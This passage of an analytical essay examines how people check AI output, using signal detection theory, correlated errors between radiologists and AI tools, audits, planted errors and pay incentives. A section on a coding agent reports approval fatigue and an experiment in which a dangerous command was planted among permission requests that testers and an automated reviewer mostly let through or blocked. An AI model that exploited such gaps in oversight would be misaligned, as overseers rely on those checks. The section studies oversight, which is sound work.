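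The criterion shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. The lack of a fall in d′ may mean that people mostly demand more evidence and seldom stop searching too soon. But unfinished searches could also have caused a real fall that was offset, because a stricter criterion can raise the computed d′ when some targets are obvious and others faint.

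People also miss rare targets in tasks they can't end early, so the quitting threshold can't be the whole explanation. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied people who continuously monitored a changing display, a task with no separate trials to cut short. They attribute the misses to a change in activation thresholds.

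A newer suggestion is that people miss rare targets because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in several of the model comparisons, target frequency added little once mind wandering was included.

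I doubt that the experiment supports such a strong title. People with rare targets reported more mind wandering on displays that contained a T, but not clearly more on displays without one. They didn't know in advance which kind of display was coming, so any difference in mind wandering that began before the search should have appeared on both kinds. Spotting a T may have brought people's minds back to the task and changed their answers when they were then asked about mind wandering. Dewis and colleagues themselves conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect, and one of their analyses found such an effect.

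Mind wandering would not fit either explanation of reduced checking well. It lowers sensitivity without a decision to save effort, unlike the calculated reduction in the looking-time model. It can also happen to someone working alone, who has no one to leave the task to.

The title of the 2025 paper states that intrinsic motivation reduces the low-prevalence effect, but this also doesn't settle whether people who miss rare targets are loafing. Someone who enjoys a task finds each minute of it less burdensome, and in the table above, a lower burden per minute makes a longer look the best policy. Motivation should therefore reduce misses among people who budget their effort perfectly as well as among those who loaf.

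People's beliefs about the rarity of targets also affect how readily they report them. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which people received false feedback that some of their correct "absent" answers were misses. They became more willing to report targets and caught more of them. At least part of the low-prevalence effect is therefore a response to how many targets people think there are, as a sound policy requires, though their belief may be wrong.

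### Looking without taking anything in

Time spent looking improves sensitivity only if people process what they are looking at, and people in the circuit-board experiment may not have done so. Dewis and colleagues suggest that mind wandering could explain "look but fail to see" errors, in which people's eyes rest on a target but they don't notice it.

In 1997, Jacqueline Duley and colleagues tested whether people missed automation failures because they were looking elsewhere. They superimposed the monitoring display on the tracking task, so that people could see both without looking away from either, but people still missed failures. Having to move their eyes can't have been the main obstacle, but attention may have been. If attending to the gauges would have made people worse at tracking, ignoring the gauges could still have been sensible, even though they were looking at that part of the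 screen.

In 2012, Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch found behavior that is harder to defend. Some people who followed an automated aid's wrong diagnosis had skipped part of the checking, but others had called up the information that contradicted the aid. The researchers suggest that some of this second group actively discounted the information, while others looked at it without properly taking it in.

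In the looking-time model, opening a reading without processing it is worse than never looking, because it takes time and gains nothing. Discounting a reading is different. A person may understand it and still have good reason to side with a very reliable aid if the reading could be a fluke, but not if it is decisive. Records of clicks and eye movements look identical whether the person failed to process the reading or discounted it, and d′ would fall only if they had failed to take in the evidence.

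### Four kinds of reduced checking

Both kinds of change can be right or wrong. In the table, each minute of looking counts as a loss of 0.02 units, and the totals cover the 910 items the AI has passed.

| | Justified | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss of sensitivity** | A checker shortens each look from 4.3 minutes to 2.3. d′ falls from 4.2 to 3.0, and the total loss is 72 units, the lowest possible. | A checker glances at each item for 15 seconds. d′ falls to 1, and the total loss is 94 units, more than the 90 from not looking at all. |
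| **Criterion shift** | A checker whose looks always last 2.3 minutes raises c from 0 to 0.77, the best value at a d′ of 3. | The same checker raises c to 2 and catches only 31% of the remaining faults. The total loss is 103 units. |

The checker with a c of 2 does worst, although a researcher would find no loss of sensitivity. They look carefully at every item and then disregard most of what they find. They may be avoiding the trouble of writing up errors, which could well be loafing.

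Even a fall in the unjustified column may not be loafing, because a mistaken belief can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a checker thinks the AI missed two of the 100 faults when it really missed ten. By that estimate no look is worth 0.02 units a minute, so the checker accepts everything and loses 18 units more than necessary. Their sensitivity falls to zero, but telling them to try harder would not correct the estimate.

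## Errors the AI tends to miss, and how a checker learns about them

Even a checker who knows exactly how many faults the AI has missed can choose the wrong policy, because those faults may be spread unevenly. Suppose 45 of the 910 invoices the AI has passed are in a foreign currency, and these 45 contain 8 of the 10 remaining faults. About 18% of the foreign-currency invoices are faulty, compared with 0.2% of the other 865.

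A checker with a d′ of 2 who treats all the items alike should set c at 1.15, and will catch 4.4 faults with 14 false alarms. The table shows the results when the same checker works out the optimal β for each group separately.

| Items | Faulty | Best β | Best c | Hit rate | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 foreign invoices | 8 | 0.51 | −0.33 | 91% | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| 865 others | 2 | 48 | 1.94 | 17% | 0.35 | 1.4 |

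The checker now catches about 7.6 faults with 11 false alarms, and the total loss falls from 65 units to 32. The best criterion for the foreign invoices is slightly lenient, so someone who has correctly adapted to an average error rate of 1.1% is much too strict on those invoices, which contain most of the faults.

Compared with accepting everything, inspecting those 45 foreign invoices saves 56 units, while inspecting the other 865 items saves less than 2. Since each inspection adds 0.05 units of loss, the checker should inspect only the foreign invoices, which reduces the total loss from 90 units to about 36. To an observer, the resulting 95% drop in inspections would look almost the same as if the checker had stopped checking.

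### When the same faults are hard for both

So far the checker has been equally good at spotting faults in both groups. But the faults that an AI misses may also be the ones that people find hard. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, took a formula from the engineering of backup systems and applied it to experts who read mammograms with the help of a detection tool:

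P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(checker misses) + covariance

The two miss rates are averages over all faults. The covariance is positive if both parties tend to miss the same faults, and negative if each tends to catch the faults the other misses.

Suppose the AI misses 10% of faults and a person working alone misses 16%. If their misses are unrelated, they will both miss the same 1.6 faults in every 100, on average. Now suppose 20 of the 100 faults are in foreign invoices, where the AI misses 40% and the person 48%, and that on the other 80 they miss 2.5% and 8%. Their overall miss rates are still 10% and 16%, but they now both miss the same 4 faults in 100. The extra 2.4 come from the covariance between their misses. If the person instead missed only 4% of the foreign faults and 19% of the others, they would both miss the same 0.7.

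In the unfavourable case, the person catches 84% of all the faults but only 60% of those the AI misses. With a false-alarm rate of 16% on both sets of items, their computed d′ is 2 on the full batch and about 1.25 on the items the AI has passed. The person is as skilled and careful as before, but the AI has removed the easy faults. Any comparison between people checking alone and people checking after an AI can therefore show lower sensitivity in the second group even if both groups make the same effort.

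Shared difficulty also affects what to do with a risky group. Accepting the 45 foreign invoices unseen loses 72 units, while sending them all back loses only 37, one for each correct invoice. Examining them reduces the loss to 16 if the checker has a d′ of 2, but only to 36 if the d′ is 0.5, a saving too small to cover even 0.05 units a look. A checker who can barely detect this kind of fault should therefore return all 45 without examining them, or pass them to someone with different skills.

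### How much the misses overlap in practice

*Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) provides data from which we can estimate the covariance. In a British trial, 50 experienced readers judged 60 cases with cancer and 120 without, once with the tool's marks and once without them. Without the marks, the readers missed 25% of the cancers, and the tool missed about 25%. If the misses had been unrelated, both would have missed the cancer in 6.2% of these decisions, but both missed it in 14.3%. The readers missed 57% of the cancers that the tool had missed and only 14% of the ones it had marked. Reliance is unlikely to explain this, because the readers did not see the marks in these readings.

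A follow-up used a new set of cases in which the tool had missed most of the cancers. Readers with the tool missed 67% of the cancers that had no mark at all, while a separate group without it missed 46%. On unmarked normal cases, the false alarm rate was 6% with the tool and 12% without. If we treat each group's rates as those of a single checker, c was about 1.0 with the tool and 0.5 without it, while d′ was 1.1 and 1.3, so most of the difference was in the criterion. Alberdi and colleagues point out that it could be rational to find the absence of marks reassuring, because the tool marked most normal cases too. But a policy that suits the average unmarked case does badly when researchers have selected many cases the tool missed.

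In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe another way a tool can lead readers to miss cancers, one that doesn't depend on trusting it. A more sensitive tool usually produces more false marks, and dealing with them takes time that readers could have spent searching the rest of the image.

Because of the overlap, a tool can improve a lot on average but hardly help readers. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic figures in which 90% of cancers are easy to see. Readers miss 14% of the easy cancers when the tool marks them and 18% when it doesn't. For difficult cancers, the figures are 40% and 90%. Cutting the tool's misses tenfold on easy cancers lowers the readers' overall miss rate from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, even though they are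 only a tenth of the total.

Current AI systems also tend to do worse on the cancers that people miss. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* compared cancers that Norwegian readers had found at screening with interval cancers, which were found between screenings after a negative result. The 10% of examinations with the highest AI risk scores included 93% of the cancers found at screening but only 38% of the interval cancers. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that, among patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, the AI marked the right place in only 3 of 18 interval cancers.

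Nobody could have caught some of these cancers. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports a review in which 19 of 46 interval cancers had low AI scores. Radiologists who re-examined the images judged 12 of those 19 to be true negatives. More effort or a lower criterion would have done little to catch those 12, so counting every joint miss as a failure of checking overstates how often people are at fault.

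*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* looked at 26 cancers on which people and AI disagreed. The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that people missed. So the two make different kinds of error, but a sample of disagreements can't show how often both miss the same cancer. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, where the AI acted as first reader, the second reader missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of these, so closer attention to its verdicts could have helped only with the other 13, which the AI had flagged and the second reader dismissed.

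People and AI models also make overlapping errors outside medicine. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared the majority answers of groups of three people with the answers of AI models. The groups were right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, on 65.3%. The groups were right on 76% of the items Sonnet got right, but only 37% of those it got wrong. Both were wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% we would expect if their errors were unrelated. Errors were more strongly correlated between two AI models (0.60) than between people and a model (0.41). A person is therefore likely to be a more useful second checker than another AI of similar accuracy.

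The overlap between human and AI errors varies with the task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on most of its datasets the AI could correct many more human errors than people could correct AI errors, but on one, Hidden Agenda, the two sets of errors hardly overlapped. Telling an AI to make different mistakes from people doesn't seem to work. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) prompted language models to correct for human errors, argue against the obvious answer or draw on other information. The correlation between human and AI errors became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

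### Predicting where an AI will fail

Separate criteria help only if the checker can recognise a risky item before deciding about it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that an AI can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if people can't tell where it is unreliable. AI is usually called "jagged" when it succeeds at some tasks and fails at others that look similar. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that people find this pattern hard to guess because AI systems lack some of the abilities behind human performance, such as monitoring one's own work, so intuitions about which skills go together are misleading.

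Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for types of question that language models often got wrong. They judged each type by its *coverage*, its share of all the model's errors, and its *error ratio*, its wrong answers divided by its right ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o had one type with an error ratio of at least 0.5, covering 11% of its errors. The older GPT-3.5-turbo had five, covering 38%. Both models are long out of date, but the difference between them is a reason to doubt that lessons about one model will apply to the next.

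The foreign invoices have a coverage of 80% but an error ratio of only 8/37, or 0.22, so they would fall below that cut-off. A type can still be well worth teaching even when the AI gets most of it right. Stringham and colleagues accept that high-stakes work may need a lower cut-off, which can be set from the penalties for errors. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a checker who can't inspect a group should report every item in it when its error ratio is above 1/9.

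In an earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, teaching people about a language model's weak points did not help them answer more accurately when using it. Stringham and colleagues suspected that answer accuracy was the wrong measure, since someone may know that the AI is likely to be wrong and still be unable to answer the question. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen made better choices the second time, and accuracy on elementary mathematics rose from 60% to 92%.

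People got much worse on some subjects. Their accuracy fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied the descriptions where they didn't fit. This matters for checking because a wrong rule can be worse than none. A checker who thought the faults were in the domestic invoices would check the foreign ones less carefully. Practice may also explain part of the overall gain, because people saw the same questions before and after the lesson and there was no untaught group for comparison.

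Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people react to the pattern of an AI's errors. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by about a cent more than failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

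People may still have noticed the pattern, because someone who had learned where the tool failed could bid less for those diagrams and more for the others, leaving the average unchanged. The response to the number of errors is more informative. If only the tool's record mattered, the chance to use it would be worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on the number of errors. Bids moved by only 6 cents across that 20-cent range. People had reason to bid less than these amounts because they had to write their own instructions for the tool, but they still seem to have given its record too little weight.

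Measurement may work better than intuition for learning which errors an AI misses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes matching an AI's measured abilities to the demands of each task. A simpler method for someone checking invoices is to keep a record of thorough checks for each type of invoice.

### How many clean checks justify relaxing

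Suppose a checker begins with no idea of the remaining error rate and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the rate is p, the chance that n thorough checks find no faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the expected error rate after n such checks is

1/(n + 2)

The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a clean run of length n would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

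| Clean checks | Expected error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 26% |
| 60 | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

When each check uses up 0.05 units and the checker can't tell the items apart, checking is worthwhile if more than about 1.6% of them are faulty. After 60 clean checks, the expected fault rate has fallen to about that level, so the checker has good reason to skip the next item. But the true rate could still be nearly 5%, and accepting 910 items at that rate would lose about 400 units, so 60 clean checks are weak grounds for deciding never to check again. It takes about 190 clean checks to bring the upper bound on the true rate below 1.6%, and an AI that leaves faults in 1.1% of items would produce such a run only about one time in eight.

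A good overall record is also weak evidence about particular types of item. Two hundred items picked at random would include about ten foreign invoices. If the AI gets 18% of foreign invoices wrong, it will still get all ten right about one time in seven. Even after ten correct results, the upper bound on the error rate for foreign invoices is 26%.

These formulas assume that each check would reveal any fault. If a check catches only 44% of faults, 200 checks that find none support an upper bound on the fault rate of about 3.4% instead of 1.5%.

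A checker's evidence about which errors an AI misses becomes out of date when the AI changes. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) compared Anthropic's system with one from OpenAI, and noted that OpenAI had released a new version the week before that could change the results. A checker whose software updates automatically may not know when to start counting errors again.

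The evidence can also go out of date when the work changes. If the next batch has 200 foreign invoices instead of 45, the AI will leave about 37 faults among 910 items, although it is no worse at either kind of invoice. A checker who has recorded only the overall rate of 1.1% will expect about 10 faults, but one who has a rate for each type can adjust for the new mix. Strigini and colleagues suggest applying trial results to everyday practice in this way. They add that people's behaviour may also change as users become complacent or learn to spot the tool's failures.

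### How people learn about reliability

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) models a person's estimate of an aid's reliability as a blend of remembered outcomes, with the most weight on recent and frequent experiences. The model's estimates were close to the ratings people gave after using an aid that was right 70% of the time. Giving more weight to recent experience makes sense if the AI keeps changing, but it works badly for rare errors. At an error rate of 1.1%, a checker goes about 90 items on average between errors, so the memory of the last one has time to fade.

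Feedback after every decision helps in some cases. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort simulated products with an aid that was right 90% or 70% of the time. When students were told after each decision whether they were right, they relied more on the 90% aid, which they had been under-using. The feedback did not reduce their use of the 70% aid, which Wiczorek and Meyer call misuse because people were more sensitive than the aid when working alone. That label seems too harsh, because a less sensitive aid still provides some information. A person with a d′ of 1.7 should move c by about 0.5 towards the verdict of an aid that is right 70% of the time.

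An AI's errors may be especially hard to learn about when they all lean the same way. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with an AI's help. A version of the AI trained on data with too many dengue cases disrupted people's sense of when to rely on it, whereas a version trained on balanced data helped them improve over time.

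### Counting only the faults found

In most workplaces nobody tells the checker about the faults they have missed. A checker who assumes they found every fault will then overestimate the AI, and will demand more evidence before reporting a fault in the next batch. Suppose each batch again has 910 items that the AI passed, 10 of them faulty, but this time the items are all alike. The checker has a d′ of 2 and starts with the correct estimate of the number of faults. After each batch they learn which of their reports were right, and set the best criterion for a batch with as many faults as they correctly reported.

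| Batch | Faults the checker expects | c | Hit rate | Faults caught | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.15 | 44% | 4.4 | 65 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 1.57 | 29% | 2.9 | 69 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 1.78 | 22% | 2.2 | 73 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.92 | 18% | 1.8 | 75 |

The figures are averages, so a lucky batch could reverse the trend for a while. The checker never decides to make less effort, and each new criterion would be right if the estimate were correct. The checker responds sensibly to the evidence, but that evidence leaves out every missed error, so this is neither loafing nor justified reliance.

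The loss grows slowly because even a checker who reported nothing would lose only 90 units. The false belief does more damage when something changes. If a new version of the AI left 30 faults instead of 10, the checker in the fourth batch would find about five. They expected twice that many at the start, so they would have little reason for alarm.

The same belief can end the inspections. Suppose each look costs 0.01 units. A look is worth 0.028 units in every batch, but a checker who thinks that only 4.4 faults remain will value it at 0.007 and stop looking in the second batch. Stopping forgoes a net saving of about 16 units per batch. It also means the checker finds no more faults, and so has no evidence to correct the mistake. Moray warned that people stop looking at a source when looking never turns anything up, but here they can stop even though they were finding faults.

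### Random audits and planted errors

The checker could correct the estimate by dividing the number of faults found by the hit rate (4.4/0.44 = 10), but they can't work out the hit rate from their own reports.

A random audit avoids the problem by measuring the remaining error rate directly. Someone thoroughly inspects a random sample of everything the AI has passed, including items that the checker accepted or never opened. Auditing only the items that the checker reported would again leave out the faults the checker missed. At 20 items a batch, auditing 1,000 items takes 50 batches. The audit should find about 11 faults, enough to show that the error rate is probably between 0.5% and 2%. If each thorough inspection takes 0.2 units of effort, the audit uses 4 units a batch.

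An auditor learns about errors faster by sampling the risky types of item more heavily. Ten foreign invoices contain 1.8 errors on average, while ten ordinary ones contain 0.02. To get the overall error rate, the auditor must weight each type's error rate by its share of the work. Some of the sample should still come from the ordinary items, because a new kind of error could appear there.

A manager can measure a checker's hit rate by adding items with known faults to the batch and counting how many the checker reports. Someone who catches 22 of 50 planted faults has a hit rate of about 44%. Dividing the 4.4 real faults found by 0.44 gives an estimate of 10 real faults in total. This works only if the planted faults are as hard to spot as the ones the AI really misses. If they are easier and the checker catches 84% of them, the estimate is about five and the drift continues.

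Planting many faults also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. Suppose the manager adds 20 faults to a batch, and the checker knows the new fault rate and tries to catch planted and real faults alike. The best criterion c falls from 1.15 to 0.60, and the hit rate rises to 66%. The checker catches two more real faults but raises 49 false alarms instead of 14, so the loss on the real items rises from 65 units to about 80. With two planted faults a batch, the hit rate would be about 48%, close to its normal level, but collecting 50 results would take 25 batches.

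Alberdi and colleagues suggest planted cases for a different purpose. They would occasionally show mammogram readers fictitious cases with incorrect output from the tool, often enough to remind them of the kinds of error it makes. This could counteract the fading of memories that Lebiere and colleagues describe, as long as the fictitious errors are updated as the tool changes.

### What usage data show about AI agents

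Large-scale records from coding agents show how people's checking changes with experience. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. At the time of a study Anthropic published in February 2026, it asked for approval before each action by default. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share is over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users.

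The two trends suggest that people change how they supervise. Someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt than someone who lets the agent run and must step in when something looks wrong. The rise in interruptions counts against the idea that experienced users have stopped watching. But experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would lead them to interrupt more even if their attention stayed the same.

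Experience may not have caused either trend, since people who trusted the agent from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026) acknowledges that some users may just be setting up the product the way they like it. It also reports that among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. That drop fits justified reliance, but it also fits loafing, because people would intervene less if the agent improved or if they paid less attention.

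By August 2026, Anthropic had found that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 97% figure is weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in 100 deserved refusal. To judge the users, we would need to know how many requests were dangerous and whether users refused those requests. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything by reflex. They may be concentrating on the decisions that matter most, though people also reject plans as a matter of taste.

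Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where an automated reviewer decides on each action. Users chose their own mode, and the flagged sessions may differ in other ways, so the gap could partly reflect the kind of work people did in each mode.

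An experiment with a planted error gives more direct evidence. Anthropic, which was arguing for auto mode as the default, had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the decline, but so could learning, because someone who has seen 50 harmless requests has reason to expect the next one to be harmless. The testers also had little of their own to lose in a test environment. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and the published results don't include how many harmless commands were refused, so they can't separate sensitivity from criterion.

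They do let us estimate how much human and AI misses overlap. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands and let 116 through. The testers had refused only 6 of those 116, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked. The testers and the reviewer both missed 10.4% of the commands, slightly more than the 9.5% we would expect if their misses were unrelated. Testers who saw only the commands that the reviewer had passed would have caught about one dangerous command in 20.

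## Whose costs count when checking is reduced

The testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment had little to lose. Many people who check an AI's work for a living are in the same position, because other people bear the losses from the errors they miss. The best amount of checking therefore depends on whose losses we count.

### One batch, three answers

Suppose a missed error in the 910 passed invoices still does 9 units of harm. The employer bears 3 of these as refunds, and customers who never notice that they overpaid bear the other 6. A false alarm costs the employer 1 unit, and each look uses 0.01 units of paid time. The checker has a d′ of 2 and earns a flat wage.

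| Whose losses count | Harm from a miss | Best c | Hit rate | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 9 | 1.15 | 44% | 0.028 |
| The employer's | 3 | 1.70 | 24% | 0.005 |
| The checker's | 0 | never report | 0% | 0 |

Inspecting the batch is worth about 16 units more than the time it takes if we count everyone's losses, but it isn't worth the time if we count only the employer's. An employer acting in its own interest could sensibly cancel the inspection, and customers would then bear 26 units of harm that the checker could have prevented. So a checker can do exactly what the employer wants and still check too little.

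Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues studied people who verified published research results with and without AI help. The help left most outcomes unchanged, but the people who had it detected fewer major errors. Whatever the reason, readers who rely on a published result have more to lose from a missed error than the person who checked it.

### Effort that seems dispensable

Free riding can be rational for the person who does it. Kerr and Bruun (1983), in *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses*, tested whether people try less when their group seems able to succeed without them. Their first experiment put 189 students in groups of two, four or eight. On some tasks only the best member's score counted, which made weak members dispensable. On others only the worst score counted, so strong members were dispensable. As Kerr and Bruun had predicted, ability had opposite effects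 on effort in the two kinds of task.

Group size made no difference in that experiment, which Kerr and Bruun attributed to a flaw in the procedure. After they removed the flaw, 73 new students tried less hard the larger their group was. Everyone's work was identifiable at every group size, so Kerr and Bruun classed the decline as free riding rather than social loafing. This means that recording who signed off each invoice, which makes the checker identifiable, may not motivate someone who thinks their effort makes no difference.

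Checking resembles the tasks where a group's result depends on its best member, since an error is caught if either party catches it. The AI catches 90 of the 100 faults in the batch, so the checker is dispensable for those 90. But the AI has missed every fault left in the other 910 items, and if nobody inspects those items later, only the checker can still catch those faults. A reliable AI is a good reason to expect few errors, but not to assume that somebody else will catch the ones that remain.

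Adding another person would make the checker partly dispensable again. Suppose a lone checker misses 16% of faults, and working as a pair relaxes both people so much that each misses 40%. If their misses are unrelated, 16% of faults will still get past both, so the employer pays a second salary and catches no more faults. Scott Sagan made a similar argument in 2004 about hiring more guards for nuclear sites. He listed three ways it could backfire: guards might share a failure, leave the work to one another, or take more risks because they felt protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system with growing numbers of guards, and the results supported two of the three. A reply to Sagan, *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, objects that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that extra guards bring no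 substantial benefit. That seems right, because if each member of the pair missed 30% instead of 40%, only 9% of faults would get past both.

### When accepting the AI's answer pays

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a rule for someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. Let the AI be right with probability p(AI) and the person with probability p(own). A right answer earns a reward R, a wrong one brings a penalty L, and working out an answer takes effort worth k. The expected payoffs are

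accept: p(AI) × R − [1 − p(AI)] × L

solve: p(own) × R − [1 − p(own)] × L − k

Both contain −L, which cancels when we compare them. Accepting is then at least as good as solving when

p(AI) ≥ p(own) − k/(R + L)

The sum R + L is the stakes, meaning the difference to the person between being right and being wrong.

Suppose the person is right 90% of the time and the AI 85%, and solving the problem takes 1 unit of effort. With stakes of 10, the threshold is 0.90 − 0.10, or 80%, so the person should accept the AI's answer even though the AI is less accurate than they are. With stakes of 100, the threshold is 89%, so they should solve the problem themselves. With stakes of 20, the two choices are equally good, because the person's five-percentage-point advantage in accuracy is worth 1 unit, the same as the effort of solving.

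Holstein and colleagues call it overreliance when a person accepts an answer they could have improved, and they blame misaligned incentives. Whether the label is fair depends on who stands to lose from a worse answer. If solving the problem takes 1 unit of effort and gains 5% of what is at stake, then with 10 units at stake in total, solving gains only half a unit and accepting is best for everyone. If the person has 10 units at stake but the total for everyone is 100, accepting saves the person half a unit but leaves everyone together 4 units worse off.

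Their remedy is a bonus for answers that people solve themselves and get right. A bonus of k/p(own), here 1.11 units, exactly repays the effort on average, so the person will solve whenever they are more accurate than the AI. That goes slightly too far, because effort is a real loss even when somebody else pays for it. With an AI that is right 89.5% of the time, solving gains everyone only half a unit for 1 unit of effort, yet the bonus would still make it worthwhile for the person. To make someone with stakes of *s* act as if they bore the full stakes *S*, the bonus should be

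[k/p(own)] × (1 − s/S)

which comes to 1 unit in this example. To set it, an employer would need to know how much harm an error does to outsiders, and would have to care.

### Paying people to solve it themselves

Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses on 180 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. An AI showed its answer and confidence level. People had five minutes for 30 images, and for each one they could accept the AI's answer or go to another screen to choose their own. By design, people tend to do better than the AI on ten of the images, worse on another ten, and about equally well on the rest.

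The baseline group earned 6 pence for every right answer. The other two groups earned 3 pence for a right answer plus a bonus if they had solved the image themselves. The flat bonus was 3 pence on every image. The targeted bonus was 6 pence, but only on the half of the images where the AI had low confidence.

| | Baseline | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without solving | 51% | 13% | 20% |
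| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Pay strongly affected how often people accepted the AI's answer. Part of that effect came from halving the reward for accepting, so the flat bonus worked much like a 3-pence fine for not solving.

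The effect on accuracy is far less certain. Holstein and colleagues report the overall differences as highly significant, but they are about a tenth of a standard deviation, and a gap of that size between two groups of 60 people is normally well within chance. The gain from 49.9% to 57.3% is where the theory predicts one, but it is only a quarter of a standard deviation, which could also be chance in groups of this size.

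Many people in the flat-bonus group chose to solve an image and then entered the answer the AI had given them. Some admitted that they did this for the money even when they agreed with the AI. The 45% overstates the copying, since people who solve images honestly will often reach the AI's answer too. If the percentages in the table are shares of all images, about 35% of the solved answers in the baseline group matched the AI's, compared with 40% with the targeted bonus and 52% with the flat one. The flat-bonus group also finished the most images, which would be odd if they had worked out so many more answers themselves.

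The targeted bonus produced the highest accuracy, but people who received it reported more mental effort and finished fewer images. Multiplying accuracy by images finished gives about 16.3 right answers per person in the baseline group, 17.0 with the flat bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. An employer who wanted as many right answers as possible in five minutes would therefore have done worst with the targeted bonus.

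### Paying for attention nobody can see

Holstein's bonuses were possible only because the experimenters knew the right answers. An employer usually doesn't know which of the passed invoices are faulty, which is why it needs a checker. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, illustrates this problem with the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If Bob's pay is the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count the money. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting that all is well, he can give that report every night without counting.

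In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till now and then, and pays Bob only if his report matches what she did. Suppose she takes money one night in ten. She pays him 10 units for correctly reporting a mismatch and 1.11 for correctly reporting that all is well. If Bob never counts and always reports that all is well, he averages 0.9 × 1.11, or about 1 unit a night. If he always reports a mismatch, he also averages 0.1 × 10, or 1 unit. If he counts, he averages about 2 units, so he will count as long as he is willing to do it for less than 1 extra unit a night.

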